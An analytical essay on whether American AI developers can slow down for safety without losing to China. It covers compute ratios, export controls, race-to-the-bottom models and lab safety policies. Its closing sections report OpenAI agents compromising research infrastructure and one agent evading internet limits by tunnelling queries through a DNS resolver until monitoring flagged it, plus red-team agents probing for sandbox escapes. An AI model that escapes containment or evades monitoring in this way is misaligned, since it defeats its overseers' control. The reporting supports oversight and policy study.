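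Parrack adds that if American and Chinese models were equally good, the United States could still run about nine times as many AI workers, enough to put several defenders against every attacker. The ratio could be higher if both countries used the same amount of compute for research. If China had one unit of compute and the United States nine, and each used half a unit for research, the United States would have 8.5 units left for running models and China would have 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1. If four American companies each used half a unit for research, the ratio would be 14 to 1.

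Both replies assume that the two sides' models are about equally capable. A rival that got ahead during recursive self-improvement would have better AI models doing its research, and it might extend its lead even with fewer chips.

Theft is a more immediate danger. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take most of it overnight by stealing a model or the methods behind it. But the thief would still have fewer chips than the victim, so it would run fewer copies of the stolen model and improve it more slowly. Parrack also sees theft as a reason to slow down, because AI companies need time to improve their security. Slowing down would help only if they used the time for this, probably with the government's help.

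The compute advantage could shrink if US export controls on advanced chips and chip-making equipment failed during a slowdown. If China's compute tripled while America's stayed the same, the advantage of 3.5 to 1 would fall to about 1.2 to 1, and a US developer could spare only 14% of its research compute without falling behind. This would take time, because China would have to obtain the chips and build them into data centres, and a developer that saw it coming could return to full speed. But a long slowdown is safe only while the controls work, and their record is mixed.

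### How American chips reach China

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and has since relaxed some of the limits. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review of licence applications for certain chips, including Nvidia's H200. The conditions in the Federal Register limit shipments of a chip to China to half of what its maker ships to US customers. According to 80,000 Hours, Beijing told Chinese companies to hold off buying the H200, to protect the country's own chip industry. They instead bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards of a kind normally used for games and design that falls just under the export limits.

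Estimates of smuggling vary widely. One network that replaced Nvidia's labels with an invented brand moved, or tried to move, at least $160 million worth of chips. Mint's *Nvidia chip row* reports allegations that $2.5 billion of Nvidia-powered servers from the American company Super Micro reached China through intermediaries. Enforcement has helped in at least one case. Malaysia began to require export permits after Washington threatened to restrict shipments there, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore then fell by about 80%.

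Renting is the main way Chinese developers get access to restricted American chips. In 2025, four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives of training data in a suitcase, planning to train a model on rented Nvidia servers and fly home with it. The Institute for Progress estimates that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. The same article cites former OpenAI researcher Will DePue as saying that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States doesn't allow them to buy.

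This trade grew out of an ambiguity in an October 2023 rule. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the rule banned exports to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" based in China, but didn't say whether that covered renting. Southeast Asian countries soon became some of the largest importers of advanced chips. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, bought more than $4.8 billion worth from Nvidia in two years, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). Megaspeed denies diverting any of the chips to China.

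### The November 2026 rule

A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 extends the controls to rented computing power. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides a company based in China with more than a set amount of compute. Linked data centres count as one. The limit equals about 750 H100s, less than 0.03% of ChinaTalk's estimate of China's compute. Data centres that already rent out more than this need permission by February 17, 2027 to continue.

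The best evidence of the rule's likely effect comes from Moonshot, which rents computing power to train its models and prefers foreign suppliers. Moonshot usually puts out a major release about every six months. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* cites a person with knowledge of its operations who said Moonshot expects the interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas compute. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, might then appear around the middle of 2027. Losing about half its compute would be enough to cause such a delay, because a training run of a given size takes twice as long on half as many chips.

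The reported delay at Zhipu is weaker evidence, because the new rule had been in force for only a week when the reports appeared and so can't explain most of the delay so far. Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. The model was already behind schedule, partly because American companies had made distillation harder, and a source said the rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. In the meantime, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and which the company says performs like models three or four times its size.

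The rule may not last. The Bureau of Industry and Security had advised that renting out computing capacity was not subject to export rules, and it had supported a bill to give it the power to regulate such rentals. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), there are signs of disagreement within the government, since the bureau's announcement says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule. Nvidia lobbied against the rule, but it remained in force after Huang returned as head of the company. He had resigned over his personal conduct days before the rule's release.

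China rents about a quarter of its compute. If the 9 to 1 ratio includes that rented compute, losing all of it would increase the American advantage to 12 to 1. By the square-root rule, Chinese research as a whole would slow by only 13%. Companies that depend heavily on foreign data centres, as Moonshot and Alibaba do, would lose much more than others, so the effect on China's lag would depend on which company had the best Chinese model.

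### Can Huawei fill the gap?

ChinaTalk estimated in April that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, was likely to produce 300,000 to 600,000 of its flagship Ascend 910C chips in 2026. The 910C is slightly worse for training than the H20, a chip that Nvidia weakened to comply with US export controls. Much of Huawei's production relied on parts it had stockpiled from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC before the controls tightened.

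Memory is another bottleneck. Only about 16% of Huawei's AI chips in 2026 used Chinese-made memory, according to 80,000 Hours, and the rest depended on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes. China's largest chip manufacturer, SMIC, can't buy the best chip-making machines. Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 950DT, won't close the gap. Nvidia's Rubin chip can do 25 times as many low-precision calculations per second, though it has only twice the memory, according to specifications given by Tom's Hardware. China does have plenty of electricity. It has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, ten times as much as the United States.

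Software and reliability also matter. DeepSeek tried and failed to train a model on Huawei chips in 2025, which delayed the model's release, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025). DeepSeek and Zhipu have since worked with Huawei on systems built around its chips. In November 2026, Alibaba's chief executive said that domestic chips would support all of its training, and the head of MiniMax told staff it would adopt Huawei and Alibaba chips faster, according to SBS's *미국 칩 규제 강화, 중국 AI모델 개발에 직격탄*.

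In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), the consultant Paul Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for showing whether Chinese chips can keep long training runs going. Chan expects China to fall further behind in the near term but to become less vulnerable to American controls over time. Astral Codex Ten wrote in 2025 that China itself expects to need ten years to catch up in chip production. If these forecasts are right, American developers would lose the least ground by slowing down in the next few years, while Chinese developers are short of chips, and would lose more with each year they waited.

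### Compute in other countries

No good figures exist for each of the other countries, but together they have little compute. If the United States has 74% of the world's total, as *Fortune* reported, and nine times as much as China, then China has about 8%, which leaves 18% for everyone else. Some of that serves American or Chinese companies. ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, from January 2025, put Malaysia's recent growth in data centres at about three gigawatts, roughly as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. Much of it was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies, and some was for Microsoft and Oracle. ByteDance also runs a cluster of Nvidia's best chips in Norway.

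The November rule gives Washington more control over who else can build up computing power. Suppliers now need licences to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for some American companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that shipments to the United Arab Emirates also need licences, except for deals among approved organisations, and that the rule will disrupt business for some Israeli chip designers. The Emirates has money and its own models, but it could not become a serious rival during an American slowdown unless the United States kept approving chip shipments to it.

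Data centres in Asia have spare capacity because they lost Chinese customers, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Tom's Hardware. Developers in Japan or South Korea might be able to rent it cheaply, which could help them train better national models. But in *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, Leicht expects that most countries will never have frontier AI of their own.

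## How competition can make developers less careful

A developer that leads by several months could use that time to work on safety, but it doesn't have to. How much of its lead it gives up depends on what it expects its rivals to do and how much each side would mind losing. Researchers have studied this choice with simple mathematical models. The leading developers have also stated in writing how a careless rival could change their own precautions.

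### Lead divided by enmity

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman set out the best-known model in *Racing to the precipice*. Several teams race to build the first true AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

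A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity toward the rival. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who builds the AI as long as it is safe, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by choosing a level below s − D. Winning that way is worth just under s − D to it, because that is its chance of avoiding a disaster. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team will therefore stay behind as long as

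s(1 − e) ≥ s − D, which simplifies to s ≤ D/e.

The leader picks the highest level that meets this condition, which is D/e, or 1 if D/e is more than 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, so there is a 60% chance of disaster. The second team could win only by choosing a safety level below 0.2, which would leave it less than a 20% chance of avoiding disaster. This is no better for it than letting the leader win with a 40% chance of avoiding disaster, because it values a safe win by the leader half as much as its own. If the lead doubles to 0.4, the leader chooses 0.8 and the chance of disaster falls to 20%. With a lead of 0.5 or more, the leader takes every precaution.

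Teams can end up at a safety level of 0.4 without anyone planning it. Suppose one team leads by 0.2 and both start with complete safety. The second team cuts its safety to just under 0.8 and moves in front. The first team cuts its own safety a little to get back ahead, the second cuts again, and so on until the leader reaches 0.4, where the second team would no longer gain from another cut.

The enmity in this formula is the second team's, although the paper gives all teams the same enmity. A leader has to cut corners when its rival dreads the leader's success, however the leader feels about the rival. For an American developer, the relevant enmity is how much a Chinese company or government would mind an American AGI that worked as intended. Armstrong and his co-authors suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects, all of which would reduce a rival's fear of the leader's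 success.

The model's leads can be converted into months. Complete safety lowers a team's score by one unit, so a lead of 0.2 is a fifth of the time that full precautions would take. If they take two years, the longer of the delays that Amodei has discussed, a seven-month lead is 0.29, and at an enmity of 0.5 the leader chooses a safety level of 0.58. With a one-month lead, it chooses 0.08. If full precautions take three months, a seven-month lead is enough for complete safety at any level of enmity, and a leader one month ahead chooses 0.67 at an enmity of 0.5.

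These figures suggest that a leading developer's nearest rival does the most to limit its caution. For the American companies, that rival is usually another American company. The figures are not forecasts, because the model assumes that an AI built without precautions always causes a disaster.

### More teams, more enmity, more information

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also compare what happens when teams know nobody's capability (not even their own), only their own, or everyone's. The table applies the paper's formulas to teams whose capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2, a range twice as large as what a team could gain by dropping every precaution.

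| Teams | Enmity | Disaster if teams know nobody's capability | Disaster if each knows only its own | Disaster if all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Extra teams raise the risk mainly because they make it more likely that someone is close behind the leader. The average gap between first and second is 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five. The one exception is that more teams can make the race safer when teams know only their own capability and capabilities vary widely, because only weak teams then cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. When capabilities range from 0 to 5 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1%.

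The paper found, surprisingly, that information can make teams less careful. A team that doesn't know where it stands has little reason to take risks, because a small cut in safety will probably not decide the race, but it has more reason if it learns that it is weak. When every team's capability is public, even very strong teams cut corners on safety if they see that their capabilities are close.

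Taken at face value, this would be an argument against publishing comparisons of American and Chinese models, because developers can learn from them how close they are to each other.

### When a small lead does not settle the race

A later model partly reverses the result about information. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2022), published by GovAI, drops the assumption that the team with the higher score always wins. The chance that it beats a single rival is instead

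1 / (1 + exp(−m × gap)),

where the gap is the difference between the two scores and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. When m is 0, the race is a coin toss. When m is 5, a team ahead by 0.1 wins 62% of the time, and when m is 20 it wins 88% of the time. The 2013 model is the extreme case in which m is infinite and the smallest advantage wins for certain.

Learning about a rival has two effects. Teams that discover they are far apart compete less, because the one behind would gain little by taking risks, but teams that discover they are close may take more risks to get ahead. The first effect is stronger when luck matters a lot, and the second when the race is highly decisive. In one set of simulations, with an enmity of 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge was the more dangerous condition only when m was above about 6. At that point a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance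 of winning, so information can do harm even when the leader isn't certain to win.

The race to AGI is more decisive if developers advance by using more compute with known methods than if nobody knows which idea will work. The strong link between compute and leads in recent years suggests a fairly decisive race, although a single discovery could still upset it. If the race is fairly decisive, an American developer that believes the lowest estimate of how far behind China is, five weeks, has a reason to hurry that it wouldn't have if it believed the highest, a year.

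The 2013 model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. OpenAI's breach of July 2026 showed that an unreleased prototype can be dangerous too. Emery-Xu and colleagues instead let overall safety depend on both teams' precautions. The weaker team then takes more care, because its choices matter even if it loses. But each team gets only part of the benefit of its own care, like a country that cuts its carbon emissions, so it is tempted to leave the effort to others. This temptation outweighs the weaker team's extra care, and the overall risk rises.

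A bigger lead does not make a race safer in every model. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a model by Stafford and others in which the race unfolds over time, and a larger gap reduces the risk when enmity is low but increases it when enmity is high. That is worrying for a race between the United States and China, where both enmity and the gap are comparatively large. Emery-Xu and colleagues advise against relying too much on any one model, including their own.

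### What the models leave out

In both models, safety only slows a team down. Some real safety work also makes an AI system more useful, since customers prefer one that does what they ask, and a developer can't hand its research to agents that might sabotage it. In the 2013 model, if each unit of safety lowered a team's score by only half a unit, the leader could choose a safety level of 2D/e instead of D/e. Halving this penalty would therefore increase safety as much as doubling the lead, and it is probably much easier for a developer to do.

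Assuming a single winner also makes the race look fiercer than it has been so far. In the middle of 2026, OpenAI was second to Anthropic in annualised revenue and still took in $40 billion. A company that can do so well in second place has less reason to take risks to be first. This would change if the first superintelligence gave its owner a decisive military advantage, but whether it would is disputed.

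Finally, each team chooses its safety level only once, with no regulator and no way to commit to a level beforehand. Changing these assumptions gives very different results. The cases below aren't in the paper but follow from its rules. They assume two teams, a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5.

| Situation | Winner | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | Leader | 0.4 | 60% |
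| Minimum safety of 0.5 for the leader only | Second team | 0.3 | 70% |
| Minimum safety of 0.5 for both teams | Leader | 0.7 | 30% |
| Leader binds itself to complete safety | Second team | 0.8 | 20% |

In this example, a minimum level of precaution that applies only to the leader, like a national law that doesn't reach foreign rivals, makes matters worse. The leader can no longer cut precautions enough to stay in front, so the rival wins with fewer precautions than the leader would have taken. This illustrates the argument against slowing down alone. If the same minimum of 0.5 applies to both teams, the leader can be more careful than the law requires. It stays in front at any level up to 0.7, because its rival could overtake it only by going below 0.5.

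In the last case, a leader that commits itself to complete safety loses the race, but the rival can win by lowering its own safety level to just under 0.8, so the chance of disaster falls from 60% to 20%. The leader's expected payoff is 0.4 either way, because racing gave it a 40% chance of a success worth 1, and losing gives it an 80% chance of a rival's success, which it values at 0.5.

In this model, a leader that holds back only partway can produce a worse outcome than one that races or stands aside. This result assumes that the second team fears disaster as much as the leader does and would take more care if the leader stood aside. A reckless rival would not, and if a third team were close behind, the second and third teams would race each other.

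Regulators have tools besides minimum standards. In a model by Naudé and Dimitri, which Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise, government purchases and taxes on AI development can encourage teams to cooperate. Both tools depend on the teams being in one country.

### Evidence from other races

The race for the atomic bomb had much in common with the 2013 model. Edward Teller, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and privately urged the US government to delay for more calculations and tests. Calculations showed that ignition was very unlikely, but Teller and others remained worried until after the first test. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the government's preference for speed partly to its uncertainty about Germany's progress. They also cite Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was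 clear that Germany would lose. In the models, a leader becomes careful again when its rival drops out, but the Manhattan Project didn't, perhaps because a large organisation working at full speed is hard to slow.

Biology provides more systematic evidence. In *Race to the Bottom*, the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied scientists who compete to be first to publish the structure of a protein, using a public database that records objective measures of each structure's quality. The most promising proteins attracted the most competition, and scientists finished those structures faster but at lower quality. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first.

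Competition for priority can therefore lower quality in practice, at least where mistakes do little harm to the people who make them. Scientists who publish a poor protein structure embarrass themselves and waste other people's time. A disaster with advanced AI could ruin the developer too, so a developer that believes in the danger has a stronger reason to take care.

AI companies haven't behaved quite as the 2013 model predicts. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that the leading laboratories published results revealing their capabilities and still invested significantly in safety. This is weak evidence, since no one knows how much they would have invested without rivals. The companies' written rules show more clearly how competition affects them.

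### What OpenAI promised a careful rival and a careless one

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that late-stage AGI development would become a race without time for precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

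In the 2013 model's terms, OpenAI's promise is a follower announcing that it has no enmity towards a careful leader. The leader could then take every precaution without fearing that OpenAI would overtake it. The promise has a weakness, which is that OpenAI decides whether a rival is careful enough and close enough for it to apply. OpenAI still competes with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, each of which would describe itself as safety-conscious.

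In April 2025, OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework* to say that it may adjust its safety requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under the framework, OpenAI normally doesn't deploy a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

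Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and quoted Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, on the new framework. The conditions make the clause much narrower than permission to match the least careful developer. But OpenAI could weaken its safeguards a lot and still be more protective than a careless rival. If the rival's safeguards stopped half of all dangerous requests, OpenAI could go from stopping 99% to stopping 60% and still be more careful. The condition on overall risk has to prevent that, and OpenAI itself assesses whether the condition is met. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

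### Google DeepMind's comparison with other models

Google DeepMind considers other developers' models whenever it decides whether a risk is acceptable, rather than having a separate clause for careless rivals. For models that people could misuse, its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists several considerations, including how well the safeguards work, how widely the company will release the model, and how capable and well protected other public models are. According to the framework, one more release probably adds little risk if similarly capable models are already available with few safeguards.

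This reasoning applies better to some dangers than others. A criminal who wants help with a weapon needs only one poorly guarded model, so a second adds little danger. But with loss of control, each developer's models add a risk of their own. If two developers each ran an independent 5% risk of a disaster, the chance of at least one would be nearly 10%, and neither developer's risk would justify the other's. Google DeepMind appears to recognize this difference, since its framework doesn't list other developers' models among the considerations for assessing safeguards on models that can speed up AI research.

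Google DeepMind can accept its protection against theft as adequate, even for models that can speed up AI research, if that protection matches or exceeds what others apply to similar models. This standard is weak if no company can keep out a determined state. A thief needs to succeed only once, and a company that matches its rivals' weak security gives the thief another chance.

In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind (2025) called it vital that all frontier developers improve their security together. The 2026 version adds that its precautions will protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection. The company has also raised its own standards. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the April 2026 update requires better protection against insiders and well-funded criminals for models that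 people could misuse, though the framework still relies on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability.

### Anthropic's conditional promises

Anthropic's rules changed the most. In the first version, the company promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI. Two revisions in 2025 changed the capability thresholds and security requirements but kept that promise. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced it with promises that depend on what competitors do.

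Anthropic's new promise to delay while it has a significant lead resembles the 2013 model, in which a leader can be only as cautious as its lead allows. But a leader in the model would still take some precautions with a small lead, whereas Anthropic's promise no longer applies at all once a competitor is close. The company might still choose to pause in that case.

Anthropic has also made it harder to use careless rivals as an excuse. If it decides that the risk from the whole industry is high but goes ahead partly because its own models add little to that risk, it must publish an analysis that compares its models and safeguards with its competitors', sets out the benefits of continuing, and describes what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that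 oversees the company, must all approve it.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and he asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't. This loss of trust is serious because a promise to be careful reassures rivals only if they expect the company to keep it when doing so hurts its business.

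The promise to delay came close to applying in November 2026. It covers models that can automate AI research, and one sign of this is that AI has doubled the rate of progress, or that Anthropic expects it to. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic announced in a share offering filing on November 10 that it had met this threshold. Anthropic based the decision on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models. The day before, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to have met the threshold.

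The change may even have come late. METR, a testing organisation, found it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by mid-July. METR calculated from the private version of the report that progress was 1.97 times as fast, according to Zinner. But most of the METR and Anthropic researchers involved leaned towards thinking the models hadn't crossed the threshold by then.

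Even when the threshold is met, Anthropic is obliged to delay only if it also has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. Such evidence would be hard to find because OpenAI and Google DeepMind are also at the frontier. Anthropic says it is still evaluating the implications.

Competition also limits what outsiders can check. METR couldn't publish Anthropic's forecasts for future models, because Anthropic removed information that it thought could speed up other developers. That is a reasonable precaution against developers trying to catch up, but it leaves the public and Anthropic's rivals unable to judge whether the company's decision was right.

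### The race to the top

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) agrees that commercial competition can drive standards down, but argues that it can also raise them. He calls the second effect a "Race to the Top" and says it was part of the reason for founding Anthropic. A company that develops a useful safety technique can publish it for others to adopt. Responsible practices attract good researchers, so rivals copy them to avoid losing staff. And when a company publishes detailed analyses of its risks, the public can oversee the whole industry better.

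Amodei's main example is recruitment. Many people have joined Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, and he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He says that after a few do, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

The spread of safety frameworks supports his argument. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, and by May 2024 Google DeepMind had become the third frontier company to adopt one, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. GovAI adds that these voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, which made the practice a legal duty for many companies.

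Anthropic's policy includes a small race to the top. If a competitor introduces a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, though it says it won't necessarily delay a model to do so. Companies readily copy a testing method or a kind of report because doing so takes little time. They have less reason to copy a six-month delay, which would hold back their own models and attract few recruits. The race to the top therefore makes precautions easier to adopt and more common, but developers still have a reason to skip the ones that would slow them down most.

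Amodei acknowledges that although the leading company has more power to raise other companies' standards, being in the lead also speeds up the whole field. He believes Anthropic's record justifies its strategy, and says the company has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a bad tradeoff. In his view, Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, which encourages other companies to do both, and the standards at the "top" are woefully inadequate. If he is right, rivals that copied Anthropic perfectly would still be unsafe, and would reach the dangerous point sooner. He likes the recruitment story, but worries that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate how much they care about a practice, and that other companies may then overrate its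 importance.

The value of that bargain depends on how safe the best current practice is, which the race models can't determine. In the 2013 model, a safety level of 1 is perfectly safe by definition. Amodei thinks developers can make the risks very small if they make the right choices. Mowshowitz agrees that today's safeguards solve most of the problems of today's models, but doubts that the same kind of careful work will be enough for superintelligence. He thinks even a developer that took every precaution it knew of would be taking a large risk.

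Both men agree that a company can raise standards without being in the lead. Amodei says a company that is behind can still drive a race to the top, but less powerfully. If so, a developer that slows down and drops to second place loses only part of its influence over the others. Anthropic would have to weigh that loss against the time it gained for safety work, and against how much its own speed has been pushing other developers to move faster.

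## What delay has cost developers so far

Developers have held back or paused their models several times, mostly for safety reasons. Nearly all of them recovered, some within weeks. Most of what they lost went to American rivals. The clearest gain by a foreign developer came in October 2026, when a Chinese model briefly scored higher than OpenAI's best public model on one widely followed index.

### Chatbots that stayed private

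Google held back longest and lost the most. Its researchers had invented the transformer, and by 2021 they had built a fluent chatbot, LaMDA. The company kept it from the public, partly because false or offensive answers could have hurt its reputation. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, four months later. Siegler writes in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026) that the race caught Google unprepared, though it should have had a head start of years, and that Google later returned to the front by some measures. Google had the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index in November 2025, three years after ChatGPT's release.

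Anthropic finished its first Claude model in the summer of 2022 and chose not to release it, partly to avoid starting a race. ChatGPT started one a few months later anyway, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. OpenAI became famous for the first popular chatbot, but most of Anthropic's revenue came from companies that used its models or built them into their own products, according to Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025). Anthropic's annualised revenue tripled from $1.4 billion in March 2025 to nearly $4.5 billion in July, and a year later it was well ahead of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have lost a huge consumer business by delaying, but it stayed at the frontier.

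In February 2025, safety staff warned Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was almost ready for release, might help people make biological weapons. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on Bloomberg, reports that Anthropic tested the model for almost a week, found it less capable than feared and released it slightly late. Amodei called the decision to delay painful, because rivals were rushing out models and he was raising money.

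In July 2025 OpenAI postponed its first open-weight model in years to run more safety tests. According to Liberal.gr's *Νέα αναβολή για το μοντέλο GPT-5 με εντολή Άλτμαν*, Moonshot released Kimi K2, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, on the day of the announcement. OpenAI released its model in August, so Moonshot had a few weeks with less American competition, but it had built K2 before it could have known about the delay.

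### Nine weeks without Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos on April 7, 2026, but gave it only to selected users because it was so good at finding security flaws. The public had to wait nine weeks for a model of similar strength, Claude Fable 5. In the meantime Anthropic sold weaker models. Epoch AI gives Claude Opus 4.7, released on April 16, a score of 156.3 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its predecessor, released ten weeks earlier, scores 155.6, a difference well within the margin of error.

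Rivals' public models came close to Anthropic's during those weeks. lmlearning.cn's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜* (2026) lists the scores for May 31, when Anthropic's newer Opus 4.8 had 61 points, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 60 and Alibaba's Qwen3.7 Max, the best Chinese model, had 57. Anthropic's actual lead was larger because it already had Mythos, which was not public.

Anthropic suffered no visible commercial harm from withholding Mythos, its strongest model, since by the middle of the year it was earning far more than OpenAI. Withholding the model also did little to slow Anthropic's research. For both reasons, the case is better evidence about the harm from delaying a release than about the harm from slowing development.

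### OpenAI's summer pause

OpenAI's first pause of 2026 interrupted development. On July 20, after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down the service that training runs used to execute code. It soon restored the service with tighter restrictions. For two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold on August 18, when OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledged "great cost and delays" to frontier research. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* stresses that the company had not paused all research, training or products.

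OpenAI hasn't put a figure on the total cost. Experts estimated that the compute used to investigate the attack on Hugging Face cost between $4 million and $15 million, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). At an annualised revenue of $40 billion, OpenAI takes in $15 million in less than four hours. The new monitoring may cost more in the long run, because it adds roughly 20% to the compute needed to run the monitored models. If all of OpenAI's work became 20% more expensive, the result would be a one-time delay of a little under one month, based on the Institute for Progress's estimate of how much time compute is worth.

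A second restriction followed on August 7. OpenAI could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced a pause in all internal Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place.

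OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in the following week, the share of the company's chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%. Researchers had found other uses for the chips, which made up for about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the compute in question and that total use dropped by only about 2%.

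Restricting one model can therefore slow work on that model a lot but slow the company much less. Some of the work that replaced Astra was presumably less valuable, or researchers would have been doing it already, so OpenAI probably lost more than 2% of its progress that week. But a paused developer will probably keep making progress.

Anthropic moved ahead around the time of the pause. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that the company's new Claude Opus 5 took first place on the Artificial Analysis index. OpenAI caught up by September, when GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 each scored 53 on a revised, harder version of the index and Opus 5 scored 51.

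### Eleven days in September and a cancelled release

On September 20, an OpenAI agent working on an information-search task got past the limits on its internet access. It sent queries to a public chatbot through a DNS resolver, a service that translates web addresses into the numbers computers use. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and the alert reached human reviewers three minutes later, according to 千龙网's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). OpenAI decided to begin a new training run with more alignment measures rather than restart the one involved.

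OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and running them internally, then resumed on October 1, 11 days later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, concludes that the improvements announced in August were not enough. ChatGPT and the service for outside programmers kept running throughout the pause. Xataka reports that the company asked about a quarter of its production engineers to focus on safety.

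OpenAI used the time to have teams of agents try to break out of its test environments. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the agents found several previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Finding those flaws before an escaping agent did may have prevented a third pause.

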